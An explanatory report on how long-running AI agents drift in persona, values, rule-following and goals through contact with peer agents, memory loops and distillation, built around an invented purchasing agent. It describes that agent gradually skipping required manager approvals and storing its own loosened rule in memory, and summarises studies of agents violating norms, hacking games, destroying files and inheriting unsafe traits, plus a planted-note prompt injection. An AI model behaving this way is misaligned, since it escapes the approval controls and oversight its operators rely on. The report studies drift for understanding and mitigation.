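# Gradual value and behavior drift in long-running AI agents exposed to other agents

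## What is drift, and what counts as influence from peers?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike a chatbot that answers a message and waits for the next one, an agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's ordering system, and it may run for days or weeks. Over that time its behavior can move away from where it started, which researchers call drift. Some of what an agent reads comes from other agents, its peers. This raises the question of whether ordinary contact with peers can cause drift without an attacker or any malicious message.

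In an invented example, a company runs an agent that buys supplies and must get a manager's approval for any order above $1,000. Every morning it reads a shared folder where the company's other agents, which handle deliveries, invoices and stock, leave notes about their work. The other agents never tell it to skip approval, but in a few notes they mention in passing that an urgent order went out before the paperwork was done. In the first week the purchasing agent asks for approval nearly every time. By the third week it often places the order without asking. Its behavior has changed, but showing that the notes caused the change would take much more evidence.

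### What an agent is made of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model plus software that runs it in a loop of planning the next move, acting through a tool and observing the result. The study does not count a system without this loop as an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says agents differ from earlier generative AI in that they can act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

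The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and running the model does not change them in the agents discussed here. Unless the provider swaps in a new model, the purchasing agent has the same weights on day 21 as on day 1. Any difference in its behavior between those days then comes from the text the model reads or from chance, since models choose their words partly at random.

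That text is the context, which is everything the model reads when it produces its next output. It opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, including the approval rule. Messages, the peers' notes, tool results and the agent's own earlier output follow. The model carries nothing else from one step to the next, so a note from Monday can affect Tuesday's order only if some trace of it is still in the context or somewhere the agent will look.

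Contexts have a maximum size, and models recall details less accurately as the context fills, according to *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a developers' guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One remedy is compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the session can continue. Compaction loses material by design. In the system the guide describes, it starts by default at 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and folds user messages, tool results and earlier summaries into the new summary. The guide's example program resends the system prompt with every call, so in a similar set-up the approval rule would survive, but a manager's remark in week one that the rule also covers orders split into smaller parts might be lost.

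When a session ends, an agent loses its context but keeps its memory, the notes it has written to storage outside the context and can read back later. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of technical documentation, describes a folder in which the agent can create, rewrite and delete files, and a standing instruction to check that folder before doing anything else. Suppose that in week two the purchasing agent picks up a habit from its peers and writes itself the line "urgent orders: approval can follow." From then on, that line enters its context every morning, even if the peers' notes have since been removed.

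Tool use also has lasting effects, because an order stays placed and an edited document stays edited, and the agent or its peers may read the result later. The most useful record for reconstructing what happened is a complete log. Anthropic's engineering post *Scaling Managed Agents* separates the session log, which keeps every event, from the context, which holds only what the model currently reads. An investigator can use such a log to find out which notes were in the agent's context when it first skipped an approval. Without a stored copy, nobody can recover the messages that compaction removed.

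Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as contact, including a file that both can edit. In their talks with industry in mid-2026, they found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose, but agents working for different employees could already come into contact through shared documents, calendars and code. The purchasing agent's folder is an example of this unplanned contact.

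### What can drift

Drift is a change from the agent's own baseline, meaning its behavior before exposure to other agents or in a matching run without that exposure. An agent that has consistently skipped a tenth of its approvals since the first day is faulty but has not drifted.

Four things can drift, and each can change without the others. One is the persona, the character and manner that training or the system prompt gives the model. The purchasing agent might pick up the clipped, hurried tone of the delivery agents' notes and still follow every rule. Another is the agent's stated views and values, such as its answer when someone asks whether approvals are worth the delay.

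A third is adherence to norms. A norm is a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that a group follows or treats as accepted. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) contrasts explicit rules with social norms, which are unwritten and maintained by approval, reputation and the choice of partners. The purchasing agent faces both, in the company's written rule and the looser practice visible in its peers' notes. To distinguish a norm from merely similar behavior, the study's experimenters privately ask each agent every round what it expects others to do and what it thinks others consider right.

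A written rule can also weaken as it is passed along. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift. In one of its examples, a coding agent's instruction not to delete anything outside a particular folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files after passing through memory. "Get approval before ordering" could turn into "keep managers informed" in the same way. An agent that obeys the weaker wording has departed from its baseline, even though it follows instructions as closely as before.

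The last is pursuit of the assigned goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. An agent's role in a team can also come to dominate, as when a verifier holds up the work by accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. If the purchasing agent starts paying double for next-day delivery of printer paper, the subgoal of speed has displaced the goal of buying well.

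Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, turned goal drift into a number. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio under a goal such as minimizing emissions, while news articles and emails from employees and stakeholders pressed for profit without ever ordering a change. The score is a subtraction:

drift = (share of budget spent in line with the goal at baseline) − (the same share under pressure)

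If the agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks at baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The tested models are now old. The measure also counts any movement toward the goal as zero before averaging over runs, so an agent whose choices only vary at random would still score slightly above zero. The same subtraction works for approvals.

### Self-description, behavior and preference

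Asking an agent whether its values have changed shows how it describes itself, and little else. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models an agreeable persona and then had them fill in a personality questionnaire. Self-rated agreeableness rose sharply (a regression coefficient of 3.95), but sycophancy, measured as the tendency to change an answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees, barely changed (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from no effect).

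Newer models show a similar gap. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models' self-ratings with the advice they gave in realistic dilemmas. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but in dilemmas that divided human judges, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

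A single action can have many causes, so showing that a model has a preference takes separate evidence. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) treat a preference as a stable disposition to choose certain kinds of task. They repeatedly offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model start on the one it picked. Unlike a questionnaire, this design gives the choice a consequence, and the repetition shows whether the choice is stable.

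The purchasing agent might say that approvals matter while skipping them, or write in its memory that it values speed but still ask for approval every time. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) caution in *MICROVERSE* that self-description, behavior and underlying preference need not coincide. An experimenter can check the agent's behavior in the order log. To show that its preference had changed, they would have to offer it a free choice, say between a fast route and an equally easy approved one, in several settings away from the shared folder. Most studies of drift measure only statements or only actions, and claims about "values" should be limited to what was measured.

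### Questions to put to a study

Suppose the company tests its suspicion by running a second copy of the agent with the same orders, but with neutral text of the same length in its folder instead of the peers' notes. This copy is a control arm, a comparison condition without the influence under study. After three weeks the company empties both folders. The figures below are invented, and each is the share of orders above $1,000 for which the agent got approval first.

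| | Before any notes | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4, folders empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reading peers' notes | 100% | 98% | 91% | 78% | 80% |
| Copy reading neutral text | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 19 | 17 |

This change is gradual drift because it grew with exposure, as the gap widened from 1 point to 19. If the agent had dropped to 78% on its first morning with the folder and stayed there, the change would be an early shift. The distinction matters because a short test before deployment would catch an early shift but miss gradual drift.

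Both shapes appear in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), a study of groups that contain extremist agents. In a simulated epidemic, over 96% of the final movement toward the extremists' values came in the first round of interaction. In a simulated financial crisis, the movement grew steadily over all five rounds. In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted nearly as far in round one as the other models (2.5 compared with 2.8 to 2.9 on the study's scale), then moved most of the way back. The effect on Claude would therefore look large if measured only after round one and small if measured only at the end.

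To estimate how much of the drift came from peers, we can compare the purchasing agent with a copy that had no peers. The agent's approvals fell by 22 points and the copy's fell by 3, which leaves 19 points attributable to peers. The copy needs as much text in its context as the agent had, because a fuller context can by itself make a model less reliable.

Real baselines can move much more than that. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had 30 agents post opinions and read one another's posts while two campaigners sent them messages, then repeated each run without the campaigners. On the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, about two fifths of the raw change in average opinion under competing campaigns was drift that also occurred without them. This comparison isolates the effect of the campaigns, but it cannot separate the influence of peers from the model's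 own leanings, because the agents in the campaign-free runs still read each other's posts. Separating those two would require some agents to revise their opinions alone.

A control arm also doesn't show why the notes had an effect. If a note correctly reports that management has raised the approval threshold to $5,000, an agent that then asks for approval less often is doing its job. Conformity is a narrower kind of influence, in which an agent changes an answer or action toward what its peers say or do because they say or do it. One way to test for it is to present the same facts as an unsigned record and see whether the effect shrinks. Conformity can be brief, as when an agent gives way in one exchange and returns to its old answer in the next. It can also recur and build up into gradual drift, so finding conformity doesn't rule out drift, and finding drift doesn't rule out conformity.

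Another question is whether the change lasts once the peers' influence is removed. In the table, 17 of the 19 points remain a week after the notes have gone. Nasim and Fay measure persistence as the fraction of the effect that survives a quiet period, which here is 17/19, or about 0.9. They added eight quiet rounds after their campaigns ended, and the effect did not fall back toward zero on any of their eight topics. However, the agents went on reading neighbors whose opinions the campaigns had already shaped, so the quiet rounds did not fully remove peer influence. Similarly, the purchasing agent's memory folder may be preserving its change. If the company clears the agent's memory, starts a new session and sees approvals return to 97%, the change was stored in the files.

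*SoK* (2026), a survey of security research on multi-agent systems, finds limited direct evidence on when peer influence has a lasting effect on an agent's goals and when the effect is temporary.

### Three grades of influence

The remaining question is whether anyone planted anything, and the answer decides how far a study bears on drift from mere exposure.

With ordinary peers only, every agent does its own work and nobody has scripted a bad example. This is the only grade that fully meets the condition of no single malicious input. *Emergence World* (2026), a study of simulated societies, reports a case of what it calls normative drift, in which an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms that the agents around it follow. Its Claude-based agents broke no rules in a world with only Claude-based agents, and committed 3 violations in 8,168 actions in a world shared with other models. Three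 violations are few enough to be due to chance.

The next grade is partial evidence, from experiments that plant a violation, or a minority that never changes its position, and test whether the other agents follow. The experiments with extremist agents and opinion campaigns belong here. Such experiments can show that agents follow a bad example once one exists, but not how often one would arise unprompted. The portfolio experiment by Arike and colleagues is partial for a second reason, which is that it involved no peer agents. The pressure came from news articles and emails attributed to people.

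This report does not cover deliberate attacks. These usually take the form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If a dishonest supplier puts a note in the folder saying that the approval system is down and orders should go straight through, that is an attack on the purchasing agent, and it calls for security measures.

The invented figures would therefore support a conclusion of gradual drift caused by peers only if two further conditions hold. Nobody can have written any of the notes in order to change the agent's behavior, and the result must hold up across repeated runs, because two copies of the same agent can differ by several points by chance. The change does not have to persist to count as drift. If approvals had recovered the day the folder was emptied, it would still have been drift, though much easier to fix.

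## How can an agent change when its weights do not?

With its weights fixed, the purchasing agent can change only through the text in its context, apart from random variation. Text can change an agent in several ways, and a fix for one may not work for another. Repeating the approval rule should help if the rule has lost influence as later text accumulated. But if the agent has written "urgent orders: approval can follow" into its memory, repeating the rule leaves it with two conflicting instructions.

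### Dilution of instructions

The simplest idea is that instructions influence an agent less as more text follows them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy might be told to reply only in French, and the other to respond with lots of joy.

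After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the partner's message with a probe, such as "What do you do in London as a tourist?", and had the chatbot answer again. They kept the probe answers out of the conversation, so the testing did not affect it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how well it followed the system prompt. For the French instruction, the score was the probability that a language detector assigned to French. The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own scoring program, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs.

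In LLaMA2-chat-70B the score fell gradually over the eight rounds. GPT-3.5 held to its instructions better but still lost about 10%. Both models are now several generations old, so these drops don't show how much current models would drift. The chatbot also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never received.

Their explanation rests on attention. To produce each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The share that goes to a system prompt of n tokens is

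π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

where α(t,i) is the weight on token i when the context is t tokens long. If a model spread its attention evenly, this share would be n/t. A 200-token system prompt would get 10% of the attention in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000.

When Li and colleagues tracked one part of a smaller LLaMA2 model, the share instead stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply from one round to the next. Their geometric explanation, worked out for a simplified model, is that the chatbot's own words stay close to the system prompt in the space of the model's internal representations, while its partner's words add new directions. If that is right, text from other speakers, including other agents, dilutes an agent's instructions more than its own text does.

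The measurements show only that attention and obedience fell together. A method that forces more attention onto the system prompt also improved obedience, which gives some support for a causal link. But in their stock-trading simulation, Arike and colleagues replaced a long stretch of trading with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than with the real trading history, so length alone explains little of the drift they saw. However, their filler arrived in one message, whereas the attention drops in the earlier study came between rounds, so dilution by many separate messages remains possible.

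### Imitation of patterns in the context

Dilution also doesn't explain why the chatbot adopted its partner's instruction. A chatbot that stops following "reply in French" because of dilution should return to its default behavior.

Imitation would explain how an agent changes while its weights stay fixed. Training teaches a model to continue the patterns in a text, so a behavior that appears many times in the context is likely to be repeated. Each repetition then adds another example to the context. The purchasing agent might find its first few examples of orders sent before the paperwork in its peers' notes. After its own first lapse, its order history contains more. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this kind of pattern-matching contributes more to goal drift than distance from the system prompt does.

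The same mechanism can also keep an agent's behavior stable. If its context contains 200 properly approved orders, these serve as good examples, and a few careless notes may have little effect. An agent that starts a new session beside careless peers has no such examples. If this is right, exposure early in a session should do more damage than the same exposure later. Compaction could help or hurt, depending on whether it removes the bad examples or the good ones.

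### Peers as evidence or as permission

A peer's note can also change what the agent believes. Suppose the agent starts out 5% confident that management has relaxed the approval rule (odds of 1 to 19). Suppose also that a note about an unapproved order is twice as likely if the rule has changed as if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent note doubles the odds, so after five notes they are 32 to 19, or about 63%.

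But if all five notes repeat one agent's remark, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the odds should be 2 to 19, a probability of about 10%. An agent that cannot see where its peers got their information will easily count the same evidence several times. This example shows how an agent could drift a long way through steps that each look reasonable, although language models do not do this arithmetic when they read a shared folder.

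Permission works differently, because the agent's beliefs about the rule need not change. It may read that other agents skipped approval without consequences, and act as if the company tolerates the practice. If asked whether the rule still applies, it would correctly answer yes, even though its order log would include unapproved orders. The two cases probably call for different responses. A message from management saying that the rule still applies would correct a false belief about the rule, but it would tell this agent nothing new.

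### Memory loops

Dilution, imitation and inference from peers all depend on text currently in the context. A memory loop lets their effects outlast that text. The agent acts, writes and stores a summary of what happened, and later reads the summary and acts on it, so its own output becomes part of its input.

Errors can build up when an agent writes to its memory. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a framework paper, attributes the gradual distortion of stored knowledge mainly to repeated summarizing that loses detail. If each rewrite of a memory file has a 90% chance of keeping the words "including split orders" in the approval rule, those words have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten rewrites.

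An error in an agent's memory can also keep the agent from seeing the evidence that would correct it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls self-reinforcing error the central risk of memories that hold an agent's own reflections, and warns that the damage grows the longer the agent runs. If the purchasing agent notes that approvals delay urgent orders, it may stop requesting approval for those orders. It then never sees a manager approve an urgent order within five minutes, which would have corrected the note.

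An agent's memories affect what it does, even where they shouldn't. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's preferences, such as impatience or concern about cost, and had them use tools in 105 scenarios where those preferences did not apply. The memories degraded the models' tool settings in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories, so extra text alone was not the cause.

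Ng and colleagues studied a version of this loop in which agents could edit their descriptions of themselves. They placed 25 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each agent had two identity files, one fixed and one editable, that listed its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Agents scored their new memories for importance from 1 to 10. When the total passed a threshold, the agent reread both files along with its most important memories and decided whether to revise the editable one. Both files then appeared in the prompt for every later decision.

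A lower threshold gave agents more chances to revise their identity files, and more of them did. In 40 time steps, five of the 25 agents made changes at a threshold of 40 (first revision at step 19 on average), two at a threshold of 80 (step 27) and one at a threshold of 150 (step 35). Each threshold was tested in a single run. In a separate set of longer runs, agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of which concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

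So an agent's reflection schedule can affect how soon and how often it rewrites itself. Why it does so is less clear. Asking an agent to compare its old and new selves may suggest to it that it should have changed, and talk of honesty with oneself may just be how this model tends to write. The researchers had not yet run agents without assigned personas, which would help separate these explanations, and they left peer influence for later experiments.

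### Movement along the Assistant Axis

Researchers can also look for change inside the model. For each token a model reads or writes, it computes a large new set of numbers called activations. These can change during a conversation even though the weights do not. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to measure how far a model has moved from its usual persona as a helpful assistant.

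They began with 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response was in character, and the researchers dropped those that were not. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get one vector, or list of numbers, for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is the difference:

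Assistant Axis = (average activations as the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

Projecting a new response onto this axis shows how assistant-like the model is at that moment. Pushing the activations along the axis also changes the model's behavior, so the relationship is causal. For example, Qwen 3 32B was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from. It normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it was born in São Paulo.

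To see what moves a model in ordinary use, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three AI models played the user.

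A model that drifts steadily along the axis during a conversation seems mostly to be responding to each message separately, and it drifts because the messages become more intense. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. If each message had added a push to a running total, its content should have predicted the movement well.

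Earlier turns still matter, since a user's tenth message depends on the nine replies before it. But the finding suggests that a change of subject can return a model to its usual range. In one case, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and it moved far from the assistant end. It returned to its usual range after a series of ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen had complied with earlier unethical requests, but after this return it refused a request about fake passports half the time.

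The models in these conversations were not talking to fellow agents at work, and they were mid-sized open models without reasoning training. If the pattern carries over, notes about deliveries and invoices should keep the purchasing agent near the assistant end, so its lapses in approval would need another explanation. This kind of drift would be more likely in agents that run for days with little to do and start discussing their own nature.

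### A small model of pull and anchor

A simple equation helps to show when influences like these produce a small change and when they produce a large one. It comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen tradition, a family of models that sociologists developed for opinions in groups. In these models, as the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains, each person's expressed opinion responds to other people's opinions but stays tied to a fixed opinion of their own. For one agent among peers whose position does not change:

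s(t+1) = s(t) + a(p − s(t)) − r(s(t) − s0)

Here s(t) is the agent's position after t exchanges, s0 is its baseline, and p is the peers' position. The peers pull with strength a, and the agent's instructions pull with strength r. For the purchasing agent, a position of 0 means always asking for approval, and 1 means doing what the peers do.

Without an anchor (r = 0), the distance to the peers shrinks by the same fraction in every exchange. With a = 0.05, the part left after 50 exchanges is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8%, so the agent has covered 92% of the distance. With an anchor, the agent stops where the two pulls balance:

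s* = (a·p + r·s0) / (a + r)

If a and r are both 0.05, that point is halfway.

| Exchanges | Distance covered, no anchor (r = 0) | Distance covered, anchor equal to pull (r = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The two agents look almost the same for the first five exchanges, so a short test could not show which one will level off. The same model can produce an early shift as well as gradual drift. If a and r are both 0.5, the agent moves halfway in its first exchange and stays there, which is exactly where the slower agent ends up.

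In this model, a falls to zero when the peers leave. The anchor, which limited drift while they were present, then reverses it by removing 5% of the agent's remaining displacement in each exchange. After 50 exchanges, the anchored agent is nearly back at its baseline, while the agent without an anchor is still where it was when the peers left.

Even without an anchor, the agent only drifts as far as its peers, so unbounded drift requires the peers to move too, for example because they are copying one another. If the anchor moves, the agent can drift nearly all the way to its peers. Suppose the anchor and the peers pull equally, so the agent settles halfway between them. If it then rewrites its memory so that its current practice becomes the new anchor, it will next settle at 75% of the original distance, and at 87.5% after another such rewrite.

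The equation is an illustration, and studies of language models only partly support it. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) had five copies of a model discuss a question from different starting positions, and found that most of the tested models roughly followed the Friedkin–Johnsen pattern, with Mistral Large fitting worst. But the prompt told agents that they could take their initial beliefs into account, so the experimenters had partly built in the influence of those beliefs. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a component to agents that updates their beliefs by a rule of exactly this form, which shows that agents can be made to follow the rule but not that they follow it unaided.

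Two other studies found behavior that the equation cannot produce. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that Friedkin–Johnsen opinions can never leave the range of the starting opinions, so the equation cannot describe a group that ends up outside it. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that agents have biases that do not depend on their initial opinions. To include such a bias, the equation would need a third pull, toward the position that the language model is biased toward. An agent could then drift even among peers who agreed with its baseline.

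Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, offer the most direct evidence that drift levels off. At each turn of a conversation, they measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token lay from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a reference. This distance, D, stayed within a narrow band and did not keep growing. They then fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

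D(t+1) − D(t) = c + k·D(t)

The pull-and-anchor equation has the same form, with c = a·p + r·s0 and k = −(a + r). A negative k means large distances tend to shrink, and the distance should settle at −c/k.

The fit cannot show that anything pulls the model back. A quantity that varies randomly around a fixed average also gives a negative k, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The runs in the task designed to provoke drift also lasted only eight turns, which may be too short to reveal slow drift. With a pull of 0.005, an agent with no anchor would move only about 4% of the way toward its peers in eight exchanges, but 92% in 500.

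### When outputs become training data

Agents can also change more slowly through their weights, because what they write can end up in the training data for later models. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Developers also deliberately train models on AI output. In distillation, a capable "teacher" model produces examples, and a "student" model, usually smaller and cheaper, learns from them.

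Some of the influence comes from what the text openly describes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied what the training data said about AI. They then gave the models scenarios that offered a safe action and a harmful one. A model trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. That figure rose to 51% when about 1% of the data consisted of made-up documents about AI behaving badly, and fell to 9% when the same share described AI behaving well.

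The good examples had a much more durable effect than the bad ones. They also helped on questions that none of the documents covered, and much of the benefit survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The bad examples made no difference on the uncovered questions. After the later training, the model trained on the bad examples chose harmful actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data.

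Traits can also pass through text that never mentions them, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The signal seems to lie partly in how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only those frequencies. In small Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect.

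Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the original weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the weights, as did *Subliminal Steering* (2026), so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation, though the effect's sensitivity to conditions such as the system prompt is harder to dismiss.

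The effect is also much stronger between closely related models. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, Tang and colleagues found that 97% of students showed the teacher's preference more strongly than any comparison student did. Among those students, the typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% of students exceeded every comparison student, and their typical increase was less than one percentage point. When a company trains each new version of an agent on records from the last one, teacher and student also share a starting model.

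Traits more serious than a fondness for owls can pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained students on number sequences from a teacher they had steered toward cheating at chess. The students tried to hack the game in 58% of episodes, compared with 11% for the original model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment also passes when the student writes the text and the teacher only grades it.

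In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) test the case closest to a working agent. They trained a teacher model to favor deleting things, then had it carry out safe tasks such as reading files and writing reports. They removed every record that mentioned deletion in any form and trained student models on the rest. In a test where the students could inspect their environment before acting, they irreversibly destroyed something in 34% of episodes, compared with 6% for the untrained model. Results varied widely between training runs, and on a more realistic benchmark a similar bias, toward unsafe file permissions, appeared in only 8% of cases.

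In all these distillation experiments, the researchers gave the teacher its trait on purpose. They did not test whether a habit that an agent picks up from its peers, while its weights stay fixed, would also pass to a student. A habit held in the context may affect the agent's output less than one trained into its weights, although in the original owl experiment a system prompt was enough to give the teacher its preference. If the purchasing agent's habit did pass on, the company could delete every record of a skipped approval before training a replacement, and the replacement could still be inclined to skip approvals. Clearing the replacement's memory would not remove the habit, because it would be in the weights.

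## Does an agent keep its persona and views through a long session?

The purchasing agent would have handled three weeks of orders even if no other agent had left it a note, and that work alone could have changed it. Long sessions without other agents are therefore the baseline for judging the effects of exposure to them.

### Coding sessions without peers

For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers who had used one of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. In these sessions, the user types requests and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, often taking several steps per request. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user messages. Most were software projects, but eight involved research or manuscript writing.

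To question an agent without disturbing its session, the researchers forked the session. They copied the context at a chosen step, added a question to the end of the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy.

The main set has five questions about the model's relation to code, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 without seeing which context had produced it. An answer gets a 3 if the model disclaims personal preferences and a 0 if it simply picks Python. A falling score means the model sounds less like a reserved assistant and more like a colleague with its own tastes.

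As a control arm, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The result is another subtraction, averaged over the questions:

drift gap = (score after filler) − (score after the real session)

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after a real session, so its drift gap was 0.83, more than a quarter of the scale.

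The researchers ran 23 models from ten organizations on one session of 9,643 agent steps, nearly all of them at 12 points along it. Seventeen of the 23 shifted by at least 0.30. Models with and without reasoning training appeared among both the strongest and the weakest drifters. A few of the results:

| Model | After filler | After real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
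| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Ding and colleagues treat the stability of Opus 4.1 as unexplained. The reason may partly be that Opus 4.1 talked freely about its preferences even after filler (see table), so it could not become much less reserved. Llama 3.3 is a more convincing case of a stable model, because it started out highly reserved and stayed that way.

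Newer models are no more alike than older ones. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 had a gap of 0.01. An operator therefore has to measure the gap for the model in use rather than assume a typical figure.

The change is also narrow. On factual questions, such as the capital of France, 21 of 22 models had a gap of exactly zero. Among six models that drifted strongly, the average gap was 0.09 on questions like "Who are you?" and 0.63 on questions about the relationship, such as "Are we friends?" So the models still described themselves as AI systems, but in a more personal way. These scores are not evidence of a change in goals or in willingness to follow rules.

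The clearest practical effect was on response length. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote about seven to nine times as much after a real session as after filler. Newer models mostly kept to strict formats.

### An early shift with a disputed size

Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight steps between 1 and 1,500 to find out when the change begins. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at step 1. Sonnet 4.6's gap was near zero at step 5 and reached 0.68 by step 25. Haiku 4.5's rose from 0.24 at step 1 to 1.00 at step 100, and was 0.80 at step 1,500. Each figure is uncertain by about ±0.4, so the later ups and downs mean little. Two of the models did drift gradually, but over a few dozen steps, which is early in a working day of thousands of steps.

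All 57 sessions together, run mainly on Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. The gap was already present a tenth of the way into a session, and it was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. When the researchers showed the model the whole session, the gap changed by only 0.01 from start to end. The other tests showed it only about 30,000 characters, which might have been too little for a shift to accumulate. Compaction did not reliably undo the shift, but a short reminder mostly did.

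Drift seems to depend on the kind of text in the context, not on the agent's particular history. Shuffled text from the same session, and text from somebody else's session, shifted the model about as much as the original session did. This fits the idea that models imitate the patterns they read, since a coding transcript is full of confident, informal remarks in the assistant's own voice. Transcripts from Claude Code shifted the same model about twice as much as transcripts from Codex, although the volunteers' projects may also have differed.

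All 23 models read the same session, which came from Claude, so 19 of them were continuing a conversation in which another company's model had written the earlier replies presented as their own. Part of their shift may come from imitating Claude, which makes it harder to call these sessions free of peers. The researchers have not measured all 23 models on sessions of their own.

The size of the gap also depends on the control. In the corpus-wide runs, it was 0.68 compared with a fresh chat but 0.20 compared with placeholder text. This suggests that roughly 70% of the departure from a fresh chat came from having a long context, whatever was in it.

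A more serious problem with the scoring is that whether Sonnet 5 appears to drift at all depends on the judge. Its average gap was +0.17 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, −0.12 when a GPT model was, and +0.04, about 1% of the scale, when five judges were combined. The larger gaps vary less between judges. Two judges that scored the same 250 answers from Haiku 4.5 put its gap at 0.90 and 0.82, and every judge's scores showed Haiku and GPT-5.5 drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

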